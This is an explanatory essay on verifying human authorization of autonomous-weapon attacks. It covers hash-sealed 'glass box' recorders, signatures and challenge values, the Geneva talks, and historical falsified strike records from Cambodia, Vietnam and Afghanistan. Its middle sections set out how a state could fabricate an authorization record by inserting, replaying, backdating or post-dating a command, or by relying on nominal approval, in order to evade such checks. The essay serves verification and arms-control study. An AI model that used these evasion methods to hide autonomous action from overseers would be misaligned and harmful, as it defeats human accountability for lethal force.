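# Fabricated human authorization in weapon engagement records

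## What an engagement record contains and what it is meant to prove

Autonomous weapons can select targets and fire at them without help from a person. Governments have discussed limits on them at the United Nations in Geneva for more than ten years. One limit researchers have proposed is a rule that a human must order every attack. Under such a rule, armed forces could keep their remotely controlled drones, but they could no longer carry out autonomous engagements, which are attacks in which the weapon selects and fires at a target without a human command for that attack.

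From a distance, an attack that a person ordered looks like one that a weapon made on its own. To tell them apart, an outsider needs the engagement record, the stored data about one attack: what the operator saw, the commands given, the weapon's actions and the times. The operator is the person who the armed forces say gave the command to fire. The armed forces also make and keep the record. If their weapon fired on its own, they have a reason to produce a fabricated authorization, a record of a human command that no human gave for that attack at that time. The examiner, who judges whether the record is genuine, may work for another state or for a treaty organization, an international body that checks compliance with the rule requiring human authorization.

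### Why the check comes after the attack

Arms inspectors do best with things they can see. In *Verification Is Possible*, the physicist Jürgen Altmann (2024) thinks they could easily check a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles, since they could visit a base and look for bomb bays, machine guns and attachment points under the wings. But by his count around 40 countries already own armed drones, and they will not give them up soon.

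A rule about who gives the order leaves those drones in service, so inspectors cannot check compliance by examining the hardware. The same aircraft, with the same camera and missile, can wait for a command or fire without one, depending on its control software. Eleven years earlier, Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, had compared the conversion to throwing a switch. Armed forces would find it far too intrusive to let inspectors read the software. Even if they agreed, and the software contained no autonomous mode, the owner could upload a modified version soon after the inspection.

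Monitoring attacks live would avoid that problem, but Altmann rejects it because it could impede military operations and give an enemy access to useful information. The remaining option is to check each attack afterward.

Gubrud and Altmann did identify one possible earlier warning. A militarily potent autonomous weapon needs long development and testing in its autonomous mode, and a state would struggle to hide such a program once a treaty had made it illegal. This argument depends on the treaty coming first, and it has weakened over time. In April 2024 Altmann wrote that weapons able to search an area and attack by themselves did not yet exist, apart from early models that may have been used in Libya in 2020 and in Ukraine in 2023. By September 2026, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) referred to growing reports of autonomous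 weapons on the battlefield. A state that joins a ban after building and testing an autonomous mode has no suspicious test program left to hide. It would only need to switch that mode on, so detecting a violation would depend mostly on the engagement records.

### The recorders and the seal

Gubrud and Altmann wrote their proposal for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and other scholars, and called it a conceptual sketch. Altmann restated it in 2024 with some changes. Armed forces already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks, and the proposal adds a way to show, months later, that nobody has altered the recording.

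Gubrud and Altmann's scheme needs two devices, a console recorder at the operator's station and a weapon recorder on the drone. The console recorder stores the video and other data shown on the operator's screen, along with footage from a second camera that films the console and the operator's hands on the controls. It also stores the commands and two identity codes, one for the operator and one for the commander under whose authority the operator acts (they may be the same person). Gubrud and Altmann suggest that the codes could be encrypted and stored in physical keys. The operator and commander would be accountable for these keys at all times, and the weapon would not work without them.

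The scheme takes one segment of this data stream, from just before target selection until shortly after the command to fire. This segment is the primary record of the engagement. The scheme lets the state keep it, since no army would hand over its targeting video in the middle of a war.

The state shares only a hash of the slice. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from data, and it changes if any part of the data changes. For example, the common hash function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. An hour of video also yields 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct the video from them, so the state can share the hash without revealing the recording.

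The console recorder contains what Gubrud and Altmann call a "glass box", which stores the hash and the time of the command. The name is a play on an aircraft's black box, since everyone may know the hardware and software inside a glass box. The weapon recorder also has a glass box, which registers a missile launch or the firing of a gun through its own sensor, a signal from the weapon, or both. It records the time and stores a hash of the weapon's data.

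Immediately after the attack, the console's glass box sends its hash and time over the ordinary communications link to the glass box on the weapon, which stores them. The message is meant to show that this weapon was in contact with this console at the time of the attack. It also allows the console's time to be compared with the weapon's time of firing. The console's time must be earlier, because a command can only have caused the shot if it came first. This comparison assumes that both clocks are accurate.

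The treaty organization collects the hashes. In the 2013 version, its inspectors visit to download the hashes and check that the glass boxes work and that nobody has moved them. Altmann's later version adds a national server from which the organization can fetch the hashes more often over a secure channel. Someone who broke into the organization's database would find unreadable strings of characters.

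Once the data no longer matter to the fighting, the organization asks for the full record of a particular attack. Altmann expects a delay of months, probably not much more than a year. The 2013 paper proposed that the organization ask only when it had evidence of an illegal attack; Altmann would also let it pick attacks at random. He suggests that suspicion could arise from reactions that seem too fast for a person, or from a swarm that splits into more independent groups than any plausible number of operators could control. The state hands over the recording, and the organization recalculates the hash. If the new hash matches the old one, the recording is the one that the glass box sealed.

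A weapon that destroys itself in the attack cannot return with its recorder. Altmann proposes that it send its data just before the attack to the control station, where a computer would calculate both hashes. This is a sensible solution, but the record no longer comes from two places. Everything the examiner receives about such an attack has passed through one station, which belongs to the state under examination.

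The seal has limits that apply to every weapon. A record is sealed only once its hash is outside the state's control, so that later changes can be detected. Until the treaty organization downloads the hash, it is stored in a box on the state's own base, and its security depends on the box being tamper-proof. The more important limit is that a matching hash proves only that the data have not changed since they were sealed, so data that were false at that moment will also match. Altmann goes further and writes that a match would prove the authenticity of the data. The 2013 paper is more careful. It says that proving a command was the action of a particular person "is difficult", and that the aim is an evidence trail that is hard to forge.

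### Keys, signatures and challenge values

Gubrud and Altmann build their seal from hashes alone. Other cryptographic tools apply to the command itself, and all of them start from a pair of keys, each of which is a number or a few numbers. The owner keeps the secret key and publishes the matching public key. An army might lock a secret key inside each console and give the treaty organization a list of the public keys, which it would keep as a bank keeps its customers' specimen signatures.

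The owner uses the secret key to make a digital signature, a number that depends on both the key and the message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but can't use that key to make one. In a toy example, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the secret key is 7. Suppose the hash of the command "fire at target 12" is 2. To sign the command, the console raises 2 to the seventh power, which gives 128, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 29, as the signature. To check it, the examiner raises 29 to the third power, which gives 24,389, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. The result is 2, which matches the hash of the command, so the signature is valid. If someone has changed the command to "fire at target 13", and the hash of the new text is 5, the examiner's calculation still gives 2, and the mismatch reveals the forgery.

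Anyone can factor 33 into 3 and 11 and then easily work out the secret 7. Real keys of this type use numbers hundreds of digits long to make this impractical. A command that carries such a signature is called a signed command. An examiner can tell from the signature that somebody used the secret key, but not who used it or when.

A signature also stays valid forever, so someone could copy a signed command from last week into today's record and its signature would still verify. The usual protection is a challenge value, an unpredictable number that is used only once and that a command must contain to show it is new. Suppose the drone's computer generates 58213 and sends it to the console. The drone will now fire only on a signed command that contains 58213. Last week's command contains 40977, so the drone rejects it.

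### One engagement, two explanations

An invented case makes it easier to see what these tools can and cannot settle. A drone has destroyed a vehicle. Some months later the treaty organization asks for the record, and the state delivers it with these four times:

| Time | Event in the record |
|---|---|
| 14:03:06.0 | The target image reaches the console |
| 14:03:08.0 | The command to fire leaves the console |
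| 14:03:08.6 | The weapon receives the command |
| 14:03:09.0 | The weapon fires |

The record also contains video of the vehicle, video of a pair of hands on the controls, and the two identity codes. The hashes match the ones that the organization downloaded after the attack. According to the record, an operator had the image for two seconds and sent the command at 14:03:08.0, the link took 0.6 seconds to carry it, and the weapon fired 0.4 seconds later. This meets every test in the Gubrud-Altmann scheme for an attack under human control.

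The weapon may actually have fired on its own. Perhaps its software recognized the vehicle and launched the missile while the operator was busy with another drone, or while nobody was at the console. The state's computers then only had to supply a command before the glass box calculated its hash. The command could be invented, copied from another attack, or a real one given at a different time. The glass box would seal the false record the same way it seals a true one.

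The four times are not equally trustworthy. The last records a missile leaving its rail, a physical event that a weapon recorder with its own sensor can register without the state's software. The other three record when data arrived at or left machines that the state owns and programs. Only those three are evidence of a human decision, so an examiner who accepts the time of the shot learns nothing from it about the operator.

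A genuine command would not be enough either. Gubrud and Altmann want the commander to have enough information to tell combatants from noncombatants without relying on a machine's assessment, and the operator to start the attack with an unmistakable action. If several possible targets are in view, they would consider a separate action for choosing among them. Two seconds is very little time for all that, although a commander who had already followed the vehicle for an hour might need no more.

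### What the Geneva talks require

The Geneva talks have so far not produced a duty to keep such a record. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of weapons and whose members decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on possible elements of an agreement. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025, ends with a demand that states have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of the laws of war. The draft leaves the investigation to the state that carried out the attack, and does not oblige that state to record its attacks or deposit a hash with anyone.

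The draft also lacks the rule that the recorders would be used to check, which is Gubrud and Altmann's requirement that a human decide on each single use of force. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and one of the ways it lists to ensure this is a limit on the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake autonomously. Such a limit still allows some autonomous engagements.

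For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, the text came closer to requiring record-keeping. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), commenting on the July draft report, urged states to keep a paragraph that required the operation of these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Traceability is important here because, in ordinary technical use, it means that someone can reconstruct afterwards how a system came to do what it did, which is hardly possible without stored data.

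The experts argued over the paragraph at their final session, from 31 August to 4 September. The Russian delegate objected that nobody had defined the four concepts, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of one of the meetings. He also wanted to delete the clause on internal investigations, which he saw as an attempt to interfere in the affairs of states. Pakistan's delegate replied to both points, saying that the clause let each state decide how to investigate, and that no one could establish individual accountability or investigate effectively after an attack unless traceability and explainability were built into the system. According to the United Nations transcript of the meeting on the day before the session closed, Peru's delegate still counted traceability among the draft's achievements, while Chile's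 regretted that explainability no longer had the same standing as the other concepts.

A United Nations transcript of the last day shows that the chair proposed to stop the clock on the evening of Friday 4 September, and the group adopted its report by consensus. The official date is 4 September, though Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. It also says that Russia and the United States, among others, had insisted on changes, and that the final version removed the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

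The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the result to diplomats a week later. He listed measures on responsibility and accountability among the agreed elements, according to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He did not say whether the clause on internal investigations was one of them, and neither he nor Human Rights Watch mentions any duty to record engagements. On these accounts, the September report did not fill the gap in the December draft, and it dropped the one requirement that might have led to a duty to keep records. The report would not have bound anyone in any case. Before the adoption, Turkey's delegate stated for the record that the elements create no new legal obligations, and that references to human control do not require constant direct control of a weapon in every phase of its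 use.

The question then went to the convention's Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. Members agreed to "launch the elaboration" of an international instrument over the next two years. Some countries had refused the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The experts will draft the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, the legal news service Jurist reported. At the conference, the United States favored voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, but under the consensus rule a few opponents can block it.

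The Gubrud-Altmann scheme is meant for a treaty that does not exist and may never exist. Altmann thinks it could be useful without one. Two rival states could agree to record their attacks as a confidence-building measure and leave the hashes with an intermediary they both trust. He believes that the technology is mostly available, that the cost is negligible next to that of the weapons, and that the main obstacle is political will. The work he lists as unfinished includes developing the glass boxes and testing them in simulations, writing rules for weapons that destroy themselves, and deciding how to treat automatic defenses against incoming missiles. He also lists fraud, which neither paper works out: "The possibility of cheating, and countermeasures against it, need to be studied systematically."

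## Which kinds of false authorization to look for

Suppose the drone in the invented engagement fired on its own at 14:03:09.0, and the state wants the record to contain a human order. The state can make up a command, copy one from another attack, obtain one after the shot, or collect one before the mission. Each method falsifies different parts of the record and needs different accomplices, so each leaves different evidence.

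### Four ways to supply a command

An inserted command is a record of a command that nobody entered. The state's software writes into the console's data that a command left at 14:03:08.0 and into the weapon's data that it arrived at 14:03:08.6, and attaches the identity codes of an operator and a commander. It also has to produce a film of hands on the controls, because the Gubrud-Altmann scheme includes a second camera. Once someone has written such a program, it can run after every shot without an operator's help.

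A replayed command is a genuine command from another occasion, copied into the record of this attack. For example, the state might take an operator's order to strike a truck last Tuesday, along with the codes and the film of the operator's hands, and change the times to today's. The forger doesn't have to imitate a person, but the same material is now in two records, and an examiner who has both may notice that the hands make exactly the same movements.

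A backdated command is given after the shot but stamped with a time before it. For example, the drone fires, an officer notices, and the operator presses the button at 14:03:20, but the console stamps the command 14:03:08.0, twelve seconds too early. The operator, the hands and the key are all real, but by now the screen shows a burning vehicle. Because the second camera films the console, the state would have to replay the earlier images while the operator pressed the button, or doctor the film, to hide the backdating.

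A post-dated command is given before the operator knows what the target will be, then stamped with a later time. For example, the operator gives the command at 13:00, before the drone has found anything, and the software stores it. When the drone attacks, the software releases the command and stamps it 14:03:08.0. The operator did give an order, but had never seen the target.

Here, a post-dated entry has a time on it later than when it was written, like a check written today and dated next week. An entry made after the shot but marked with an earlier time is backdated. If an officer adds a note at 15:10 and marks it 15:10, the entry is late, but its time is correct.

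| Kind of command | What the state forges | When it acts | Who takes part | Trace it could leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted | The command, its times and the film of the hands | During the attack, or between the shot and the seal | Programmers and whoever controls the keys | An operator who was elsewhere; no radio signal that matches the command |
| Replayed | The times and the connection to this target | During the attack, or between the shot and the seal | Someone with access to old records; the operator need not know | The same command or film in another record |
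| Backdated | The time of the command and the images on the operator's screen | Between the shot and the seal | The operator and someone who can change the time stamp | An outside clock that disagrees; a burning vehicle in the film |
| Post-dated | The time of the command and the operator's view of the target | Before the mission, then again during the attack | The operator and the programmers who store and release the command | A command without details of the target; an operator who was elsewhere at 14:03 |

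A forger can also mix these methods, for example by pairing an inserted command with an old film of the operator's hands.

### Before the seal and after it

All four kinds of command can enter the record before the glass box seals it, and even a perfect seal then preserves the false entry. For example, the true record, A, might contain no command, while a false record, B, contains one at 14:03:08.0. If the state's computers pass B to the glass box, B will still match its hash months later. If an officer then handed over A, its hash would differ, and the test would mark the true record as altered.

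Altmann writes that a hash could ensure that the information the state hands over is "correct and complete". But if the recorder never received film of an empty chair at the console, the hash can't show that the film is missing.

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes a warhead owner's strong incentive to cheat the measurement itself. Under New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, inspectors mainly tested whether their neutron detectors responded to a known source, and did little or nothing to detect software tampering. An inspector who feeds a test file into a glass box and gets the right hash has made a similar check. It confirms that the box works, but the computer that sends data to the box in wartime may still send false data.

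Altering the record after sealing is much harder. The state would have to break into the glass box and replace the hash, or find a second record with the same hash, and there is no publicly known way to construct one for SHA-256.

The seal is useful mainly because it limits the time available to forge a record. If the hash leaves the state's control seconds after the shot, nobody has time to discuss what the record should contain. The state would have to prepare the forgery in advance, probably as software on many consoles, and the more consoles have it, the more people are likely to know about it. If the hash stays on a base until the next inspection, a few people would have time to try to falsify a single record.

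### True records that can mislead

Some records give a wrong impression of human control even though nothing in them is forged. The most common kind is probably nominal approval, in which a real person gives a real command without judging the target. If the operator in the invented engagement pressed the button at 14:03:08.0 because the software had drawn a red box around the vehicle, all four times and the film of the hands are still accurate.

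The best-known figures on such approvals come from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender, an AI system that marked people as suspected militants. According to the passage published by Longreads (2024), one of his sources normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, only to check that the target was male. The account reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes a Lavender user who handled dozens of targets a day and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

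Abraham spoke to six intelligence officers, and one of them estimated the 20 seconds from their own practice. The Israeli military replied, in a statement quoted by The Conversation, that analysts must independently examine each target to verify that it meets the legal definitions. That is the rule, and the officer was describing what happened under it. The 20 seconds also measure something different from the two seconds in the invented engagement, because the Israeli officers approved people on a list and other automated systems later worked out when a target had come home, according to Fortune (2024).

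Figures from the 2026 war with Iran are even less direct. American forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported from various media accounts, and after three weeks the pace settled at 300 to 500 a day. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people worked in parallel, so the rate doesn't show how long each approval took. Defense One (2026) noted that American policy still required humans to select all targets, but took an accidental strike on a girls' school as a sign that targeting could now outpace people's ability to validate targets.

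Checking signatures and clocks cannot expose a nominal approval, because the person, the key and the time are all genuine. The examiner has to determine what the operator could have known at the time of the command, and then whether the rule requires more than that.

A single order can also cover many attacks. Gubrud and Altmann complained that the American definition of target selection allows for "a specific group of targets", which leaves open whether an operator with only one group in view could simply say "Go". *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a more elaborate arrangement, in which software applies the commander's judgment, encoded in advance, to each engagement before the system acts. The proposal leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. If an army used it for them, an accurate record might show one human order and fifty verdicts by software. Presenting those verdicts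 as fifty human commands would make the record a fabrication.

An attack in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 had a somewhat similar structure. People programmed a Russian drone to fly to a particular gas station, and once it got close it chose its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks. It hit a wall and killed three civilians. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, bases this account on drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the team that examined the wreckage. The drone was autonomous under the widely cited American definition, quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), which covers weapons that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". Yet a truthful record would contain a human order to attack the gas station. An examiner would need to know whether the rule requires a person to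 choose the tank or only the station.

Finally, there may be no record. In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 in which drones hunted Russian soldiers with no human control. The drones flew three to five kilometers to a section of the front and began to search for targets, according to the Ukrainian news site Glavnoe. "There is no connection to the drone at all," he said. Human pilots flew other drones in afterward and found that the first drones had hit "a couple of soldiers and one truck".

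The evidence for this test is thin. Kokhanovskyy was not there, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. The accounts also differ on the number of drones. Wilkins's *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers* describes a single quadcopter, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) a swarm of ten. In the latter, researcher Gerald Mako warns that such weapons may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations easier to deny.

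If the account is true, the test stayed out of public view for two years without a forged record. Ukraine bans fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people, as Tom's Hardware reported, but no outsider was entitled to ask for the data. Under a treaty with registered weapons, such a test would be harder to hide. The weapon's recorder would have logged a shot, and the treaty organization would find no matching command from a console. The state would then have a reason to forge one. The piloted drones that inspect the damage could help it do so, since they bring back genuine images of the right place, though taken after the attack.

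### Two borderline cases

Suppose the drone's software commits to the shot at 14:03:07.5, after which nothing will stop it. The operator, unaware of this, presses the button at 14:03:08.0. The command arrives at 14:03:08.6, and the missile leaves at 14:03:09.0. The authorization is not fabricated, because a human gave this command for this attack at the recorded time. But the attack was still an autonomous engagement, because the missile would have left at the same moment if the operator had not pressed the button.

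This attack would pass the Gubrud-Altmann test, which requires the command to come before the shot. A better test is whether the weapon would have fired without the command. To apply it, the examiner needs the weapon's own log of when it committed to firing. If the state removes that entry before sealing the record, it has falsified the record without altering the command. If the operator presses the button after the missile has left and the console stamps the true time, the record is accurate evidence of a violation. If the console stamps an earlier time, the command is backdated.

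*Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) separates weapons with a human "in the loop", who selects and engages the targets, from those with a human "on the loop", who supervises and can override the machine. A rule that a human must order every attack requires a human in the loop. A record that presents an operator's failure to object as a command wrongly describes a human on the loop as one in the loop. It would make little difference if the operator could have stopped the drone until the last moment.

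In the other case, an officer signs fifty commands before a mission. If the commands name fifty bridges that the officer has studied, and the record gives the true time of signing, a person has ordered each attack. The officer may have judged badly, or the situation may have changed by the time the weapons arrive, but nothing has been forged. If the commands are blank and the software fills in a target whenever it finds one, the officer has not ordered any particular attack. If the record still gives the true time of signing, the commands amount to a blanket order, which breaks a rule that requires a human to choose each target. If the software also stamps each command with the time of the attack, the commands are post-dated.

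In an intermediate case, the officer knows all fifty bridges, but the software stamps the commands with later times, perhaps to suggest that someone checked for civilians just before each strike. Although a person chose the targets, the record is still a fabricated authorization, because nobody gave those commands at those times, and the false times hide that nobody checked again.

### Why a state would forge when a soldier can press a button

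A state might not need any of these methods if it can have a soldier press a button to approve each target the software picks. The record would then be true, the signature would verify, and no programmer could later reveal a secret forgery program. This approach seems sufficient for a slow drone over a single vehicle with a good radio link. Nominal approval is easier and safer for the state than forgery, so an examiner should expect to meet it more often. But it works only if the soldier can press the button in time, for every weapon, over a working link, and does so before the shot.

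Speed is the first thing that can rule out a claimed human authorization. Altmann considers reaction time probably the strongest military motive for autonomous attack, since a delay against a roughly equal enemy can mean losing the target or one's own weapon. In the invented engagement, three seconds pass between the arrival of the image and the shot. If the vehicle was visible for only one second between two buildings, an operator could not have ordered that shot in response to the image. A forger would have to backdate the image and the command to a time when the vehicle was still out of sight, and other footage might expose the contradiction.

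Some fast weapons don't create this motive. Gubrud and Altmann would exempt some systems that intercept missiles and shells, provided that humans supervise them and they never engage people autonomously. A state that used an exempt system would have no reason to invent an operator's command for it.

A state may also have more weapons than operators. Kokhanovskyy is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones in which people are needed only at the last step, according to a June article in Small Wars Journal (2026). If one operator spent two seconds on each of 64 targets, the last would wait more than two minutes, long enough for an attacking drone flying at 50 meters per second to cover over six kilometers. Interceptors might qualify for an exemption, but a swarm of the same size sent to attack vehicles would not. Kallenborn doubts that people have the cognitive capacity to control hundreds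 of drones at once. The army could train more operators, which is expensive, or let one press of the button cover a group, which may break the rule. A program that inserts a separate command for each shot would avoid both problems, but the records would then show a few operators doing an implausible amount of work.

Having more operators does not help when the enemy jams the radio link. Jamming is a large part of why armies in Ukraine want autonomy. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes Russia moving beyond remote control under pressure from electronic warfare and heavy losses. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator.

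A human may have chosen the target even if the drone later lost its link. Kramer describes earlier drones that use AI only for the "last mile", after a remote pilot has selected the target. If the link fails at that stage, the record can truthfully contain the pilot's command. If it fails earlier, the drone must give up the attack or choose a target by itself, and pressing a button on the ground has no effect. To hide that the drone chose its own target, the state would have to forge the arrival of a command at a weapon that had no link to its console. The Gubrud-Altmann scheme requires the console's hash and time to reach the weapon immediately after the shot, so the state would also have to explain why they did not.

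This forgery would not work for drones that cannot receive commands. According to CSIS, Ukrainian specialists who examined Russia's V2U drones found that they lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. The drones that Kramer describes had no antennas. Kallenborn calls an apparent inability to receive remote input strong evidence that a drone operated autonomously. A state that planned to fabricate commands would therefore want to fit its weapons with a working radio, even if it never intended to use it.

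The remaining motive appears only after the attack. Suppose that the vehicle in the invented engagement was carrying a family, and that the drone fired because of a software fault or because a local unit had switched on an autonomous mode without permission. The state now faces two accusations, that it killed civilians and that it let a machine choose them. A human command in the record would remove the second accusation and let the state describe the deaths as an operator's honest mistake. The forger might also be the local unit, hiding the attack from its own government. Armed forces have falsified strike records before. A policy of having a soldier press the button for every target doesn't help the forger here, because nobody pressed it this time. The unit has to backdate or insert a command before the hash leaves its control. If the hash leaves within seconds, the unit will probably be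 too late, because somebody must first learn who was in the vehicle, decide to hide what happened and persuade an operator to lie.

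## How falsified strike records were exposed in the past

There is no well-documented case of a state forging a human order for an attack by an autonomous weapon. But armed forces have falsified other facts in strike records to make attacks look authorized or lawful, and some of these falsifications were exposed in hearings and official inquiries. In 1969 and 1970 the American military recorded bombing raids on Cambodia as raids on South Vietnam. In 1972 an American air wing reported enemy fire over North Vietnam whether or not anyone had fired. In Afghanistan, according to an Australian inquiry, special forces soldiers placed weapons beside people they had killed and photographed the result. These cases give an examiner some idea of who exposes false records, and whether anyone would be in a position to do so if software wrote them.

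### Cambodia: a false location

In March 1969 President Richard Nixon began Operation Menu, the bombing of North Vietnamese troops in Cambodia, which was technically neutral. He wanted to avoid protests against a wider war and did not tell even the Secretary of the Air Force, according to Clodfelter's *Examining the Lavelle Affair 54 Years Later* (2026).

The deception began before takeoff, when officers briefed the B-52 crews on a target in South Vietnam. The bombers set out for it, but the navigators knew that new coordinates would arrive at the last minute, according to Texas Tech University, and the crews bombed that location instead. The report after the strike named the original target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia* reports that staff destroyed the records of the real target and that a few officials learned the truth through private channels.

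This method resembles a replayed command, because it used a genuine order for one target to document an attack on another. The date, aircraft and bomb load in the report could all be true, so checking them would not have exposed the falsification.

The B-52s made 3,695 attacks in 14 months, by American Heritage's count. No reliable figure exists for how many people knew, but they included navigators, radar crews, some of the staff who handled the reports, and the officials with clearance. The New York Times reported the bombing while it was still going on, but the false records persisted. As late as the spring of 1973, the Senate Armed Services Committee received monthly figures on the air war that it soon discovered were incomplete, according to Clemson University's list of the hearings.

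That July a retired major, Hal Knight, testified to the committee. He had supervised radar crews in South Vietnam and helped falsify the records of at least two dozen missions. Knight had handled only a small part of the campaign, but he could describe the procedure.

He could not establish who had approved the false reporting. Melvin Laird, the former Secretary of Defense, insisted for three weeks that he had never ordered anyone to falsify documents. The committee then released a top-secret memorandum of 20 November 1969 from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. It showed that Laird had approved the false reporting, as Time's *More Revelations on Bombing* reported.

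### North Vietnam: enemy fire on a form

By 1971 the United States had officially stopped bombing North Vietnam but still flew unarmed reconnaissance aircraft over it, escorted by fighters. Under the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may shoot, the fighters could strike a missile or antiaircraft site only if it fired at American aircraft or was "activated against" them. An attack without such enemy action broke the rules, so enemy action had the same role in these records as a human command would have under the treaty.

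General John Lavelle took command of the air war in July 1971. His pilots had a device that sounded a tone when a missile site's radar locked on to them. Late that year the North Vietnamese linked their radars, so missile crews could track an aircraft using data from other stations and switch on their own radar for only an instant. Lavelle concluded that radar was always activated against aircraft over the North.

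On 23 January 1972, Lavelle's aircraft bombed the airfield at Dong Hoi. In Clodfelter's account, a reconnaissance crew radioed that the raid had succeeded and that the enemy had not reacted. Lavelle heard the message and said that the crew could not report "no reaction." He later told Congress he had meant that the enemy's radar had reacted. His director of operations, Major General Alton Slay, told the wing commander to report that the enemy had fired. Intelligence analysts at the wing's base at Udorn, Thailand, then filled in the standard form, which a computer read from punch cards. The form had categories for missiles, antiaircraft artillery, small arms and MiG fighters, but none for radar. The analysts chose antiaircraft artillery, and they repeated the process after later raids.

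The wing commander also sent Slay a detailed, accurate account of each mission. Lavelle passed these accounts to General Creighton Abrams, the American commander in Vietnam, and summaries of them reached Nixon from February onward. The false version went into the routine files, and Slay doubted that anyone above the rank of sergeant looked at the form.

Sergeant Lonnie Franks, a 23-year-old intelligence specialist at Udorn, exposed falsified strike reports in a one-page letter he mailed to Senator Harold Hughes of Iowa on 25 February, according to Harrington's *Exposing falsified Vietnam War documents*. In a 1972 radio interview quoted in WGBH's *Family Fights for Honor of Rogue Vietnam General* (2012), Hughes said Franks had written that he and his colleagues had been reporting antiaircraft and missile fire against American planes "whether they have or not."

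The Air Force sent its inspector general to investigate. He attributed 28 unauthorized missions, comprising 147 flights, to Lavelle. The chief of staff relieved Lavelle of command and then announced Lavelle's retirement "for personal and health reasons." The New York Times soon reported that there were other reasons, and both houses of Congress held hearings. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the affair was exposed only because of the letter.

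The Defense Department's general counsel told senators in 1973 that investigators could confidently rule out enemy fire on only one of the 28 missions, the Dong Hoi raid of 23 January. Crews had received ground fire on the first two raids, in November 1971. Pilots can easily miss antiaircraft fire, so even a crew that saw none could not be sure there had been none. Franks had exposed the practice, but investigators still could not tell which other reports were false.

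### Whether Lavelle had permission

Until his death in 1979, Lavelle denied that he had acted without authority. He said Laird had told him to make maximum use of the authority he had. At a December 1971 conference in Honolulu, a general relayed a message that commanders should apply the rules more aggressively and could expect the Joint Chiefs' support.

*Lavelle, Nixon, and the White House Tapes* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2007) introduced the strongest evidence for Lavelle, Nixon's secret recordings. On 3 February 1972, Nixon told his ambassador to South Vietnam that Abrams could hit missile sites, and added, "Do it, but don't say it." He also asked who would say that the enemy had not fired.

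The Pentagon later asked the Senate to restore Lavelle's fourth star, with President Obama's support, but the Armed Services Committee refused in December 2010. A defense law for fiscal year 2025 gave him a third star after a review led by former FBI director William Webster. Clodfelter, a retired National War College professor who wants the fourth star restored, argues that neither the committee nor Webster's team examined essential documents that remained classified until late 2015.

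The tapes are good evidence that Nixon wanted more bombing and less publicity. But he spoke to the ambassador eleven days after the raid on Dong Hoi, so that conversation could not have authorized it. Even with permission to bomb, the report of antiaircraft fire would have been false. Clodfelter argues more convincingly that Lavelle told his superiors what had happened and did not mean to deceive anyone, which may clear Lavelle even though the form was false.

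The form also contributed to the deception. Once the analysts could not report "no reaction," they had to pick one of four kinds of enemy action, and none matched what Lavelle says he meant. An engagement record could create similar pressure if its software required an entry for the operator's command before a file could be closed, so the record should let a unit state that nobody gave a command.

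### Afghanistan: planted weapons and standard phrases

In 2016 Major General Paul Brereton, an army reservist and judge, began investigating rumors about Australian special forces. The *Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force Afghanistan Inquiry Report* (2020) found credible information that Australian soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 people in 23 incidents. Most of the incidents were in 2012 and 2013, according to the Australian Department of Defence. "Credible information" means roughly that there are reasonable grounds to suppose something happened, a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

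Some soldiers carried "throwdowns," such as pistols, radios and grenades, and placed them with the dead before taking the official photographs. Brereton thinks the practice probably began as a way to avoid questions when a lawful target turned out to be unarmed, and that soldiers later used it to hide murder. Hashing each photograph as it was taken would not have revealed the deception, because the soldiers staged the scene and did not alter the images.

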